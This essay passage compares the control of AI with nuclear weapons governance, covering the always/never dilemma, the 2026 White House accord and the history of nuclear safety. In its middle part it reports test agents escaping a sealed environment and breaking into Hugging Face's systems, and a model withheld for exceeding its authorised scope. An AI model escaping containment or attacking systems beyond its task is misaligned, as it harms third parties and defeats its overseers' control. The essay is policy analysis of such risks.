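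Even in wartime those powers have limits. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence orders ahead of others, but it is unclear whether this extends to making a company retrain a model it considers unsafe. The government has never faced this problem with the bomb, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of all fissile material and of the plants that made it.

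Limits on what the government can do with AI might help with restraint. If an American company will not allow its model to choose targets on its own, a rival has slightly less reason to fear an attack that no person ordered. But this is little reassurance while the government is trying to remove the limit and can turn to another supplier.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to accept internal controls and an external auditor and to set up a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not give the government a right to use the models or to stop a release. War on the Rocks argues that presidents face impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment and officers who may refuse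 an illegal order, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors.

Some members of Congress want AI controls closer to the nuclear ones. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause AI development until a federal agency writes rules. A column in La Nación says the bill's penalties, including 20 years in prison, copy those for unauthorised work on nuclear weapons. The columnist doubts that a court could apply such a law, because there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence.

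The two efforts also handle dissent differently. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japanese cities without warning. The petition stalled in the chain of command, and the government kept it secret for years. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, along with Anthropic's chief executive, publicly asked the government to build the technical means for slowing automated AI development. This openness is much better for public debate, but it also shows rivals that many of the people who build American AI want to slow it down. Rivals may wonder how far these people would go along with a government that wanted to use the technology as a threat.

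### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps with one goal often hurts the other. A lock that keeps a thief from arming a bomb can also stop a crew that hasn't received the code. One early warhead for the Polaris submarine had a safety device that could jam. Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* (2013) that engineers came to fear that at least three-quarters of those warheads would not have exploded.

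Deterrence depends on a weapon attacking when ordered and only when ordered. The expected harm to a rival is halved if the weapon works only half the time. If it might also attack without orders, the rival is less sure that complying will keep it safe, and so has a reason to strike first.

AI agents have already attacked a target that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to complete a cybersecurity task that its designers thought impossible. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Pentagon requires nuclear weapons to stay safe, secure and under positive control, which it calls "surety". War on the Rocks compares the incident with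 this requirement and concludes that surety looks much harder to achieve for AI.

The agents were being tested on their ability to break into systems, so the incident doesn't show how often a model doing ordinary work would exceed its orders. But even rare failures become likely when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one did. The agents at OpenAI were not independent, though, because they could pass on what they had found.

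OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company later dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Around the same time, it paused training of its latest models after another incident. La Nación's complaint that companies talk about pausing but never do it is therefore out of date. These decisions are good evidence that a company can put "never" first when it has doubts. They also weaken deterrence. "Always" would have failed for an armed force that had built its plans around GPT-6.1 Astra, because it would not have had the model in October.

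Defenders of investment reasonably reply that control of nuclear weapons was also poor at first and improved with money and effort. In December 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop the allies from using them. A month later, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer at the Sandia laboratory later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

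The government then paid for better controls. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit for new designs of one accidental nuclear explosion in a billion weapon lifetimes in normal conditions, and one in a million accidents such as fires or crashes. Sandia developed a system that isolated the firing circuit unless it received a unique signal. The first bombs with this system entered the stockpile in 1977, 16 years after the crash in North Carolina, and many older weapons stayed in service long afterwards. People still made mistakes. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States.

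This history gives reason to expect that AI control will improve too, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to want it, since few customers will pay for an agent that attacks strangers. But the nuclear engineers had the advantage that a bomb does not look for a way around its lock, and they could work out which signals should be allowed to reach a detonator and block the rest. Specialists at the federation's meeting described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, which makes it hard to certify a model for a use that nobody has tested. Models also change every few months, so a safety case for one may not hold for the next.

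Technical controls are also only part of the answer. In an essay for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that misperception, bad communication and badly run organisations caused some of the worst nuclear scares, and that AI developers need a culture of safety as well as obedient models. In another essay, Austin Long describes Perimetr, a partly automatic system that the Soviet Union built to ensure "always". Once the leadership had switched it on and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further orders. Long thinks Soviet leaders wanted it because they trusted neither their generals nor a successor with the decision. A government with the same fears might give an AI more control than its engineers advise.

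The United States could also refit or retire its nuclear weapons because it owned all of them and knew where they were. But it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, no matter how much it invests in a safer one.
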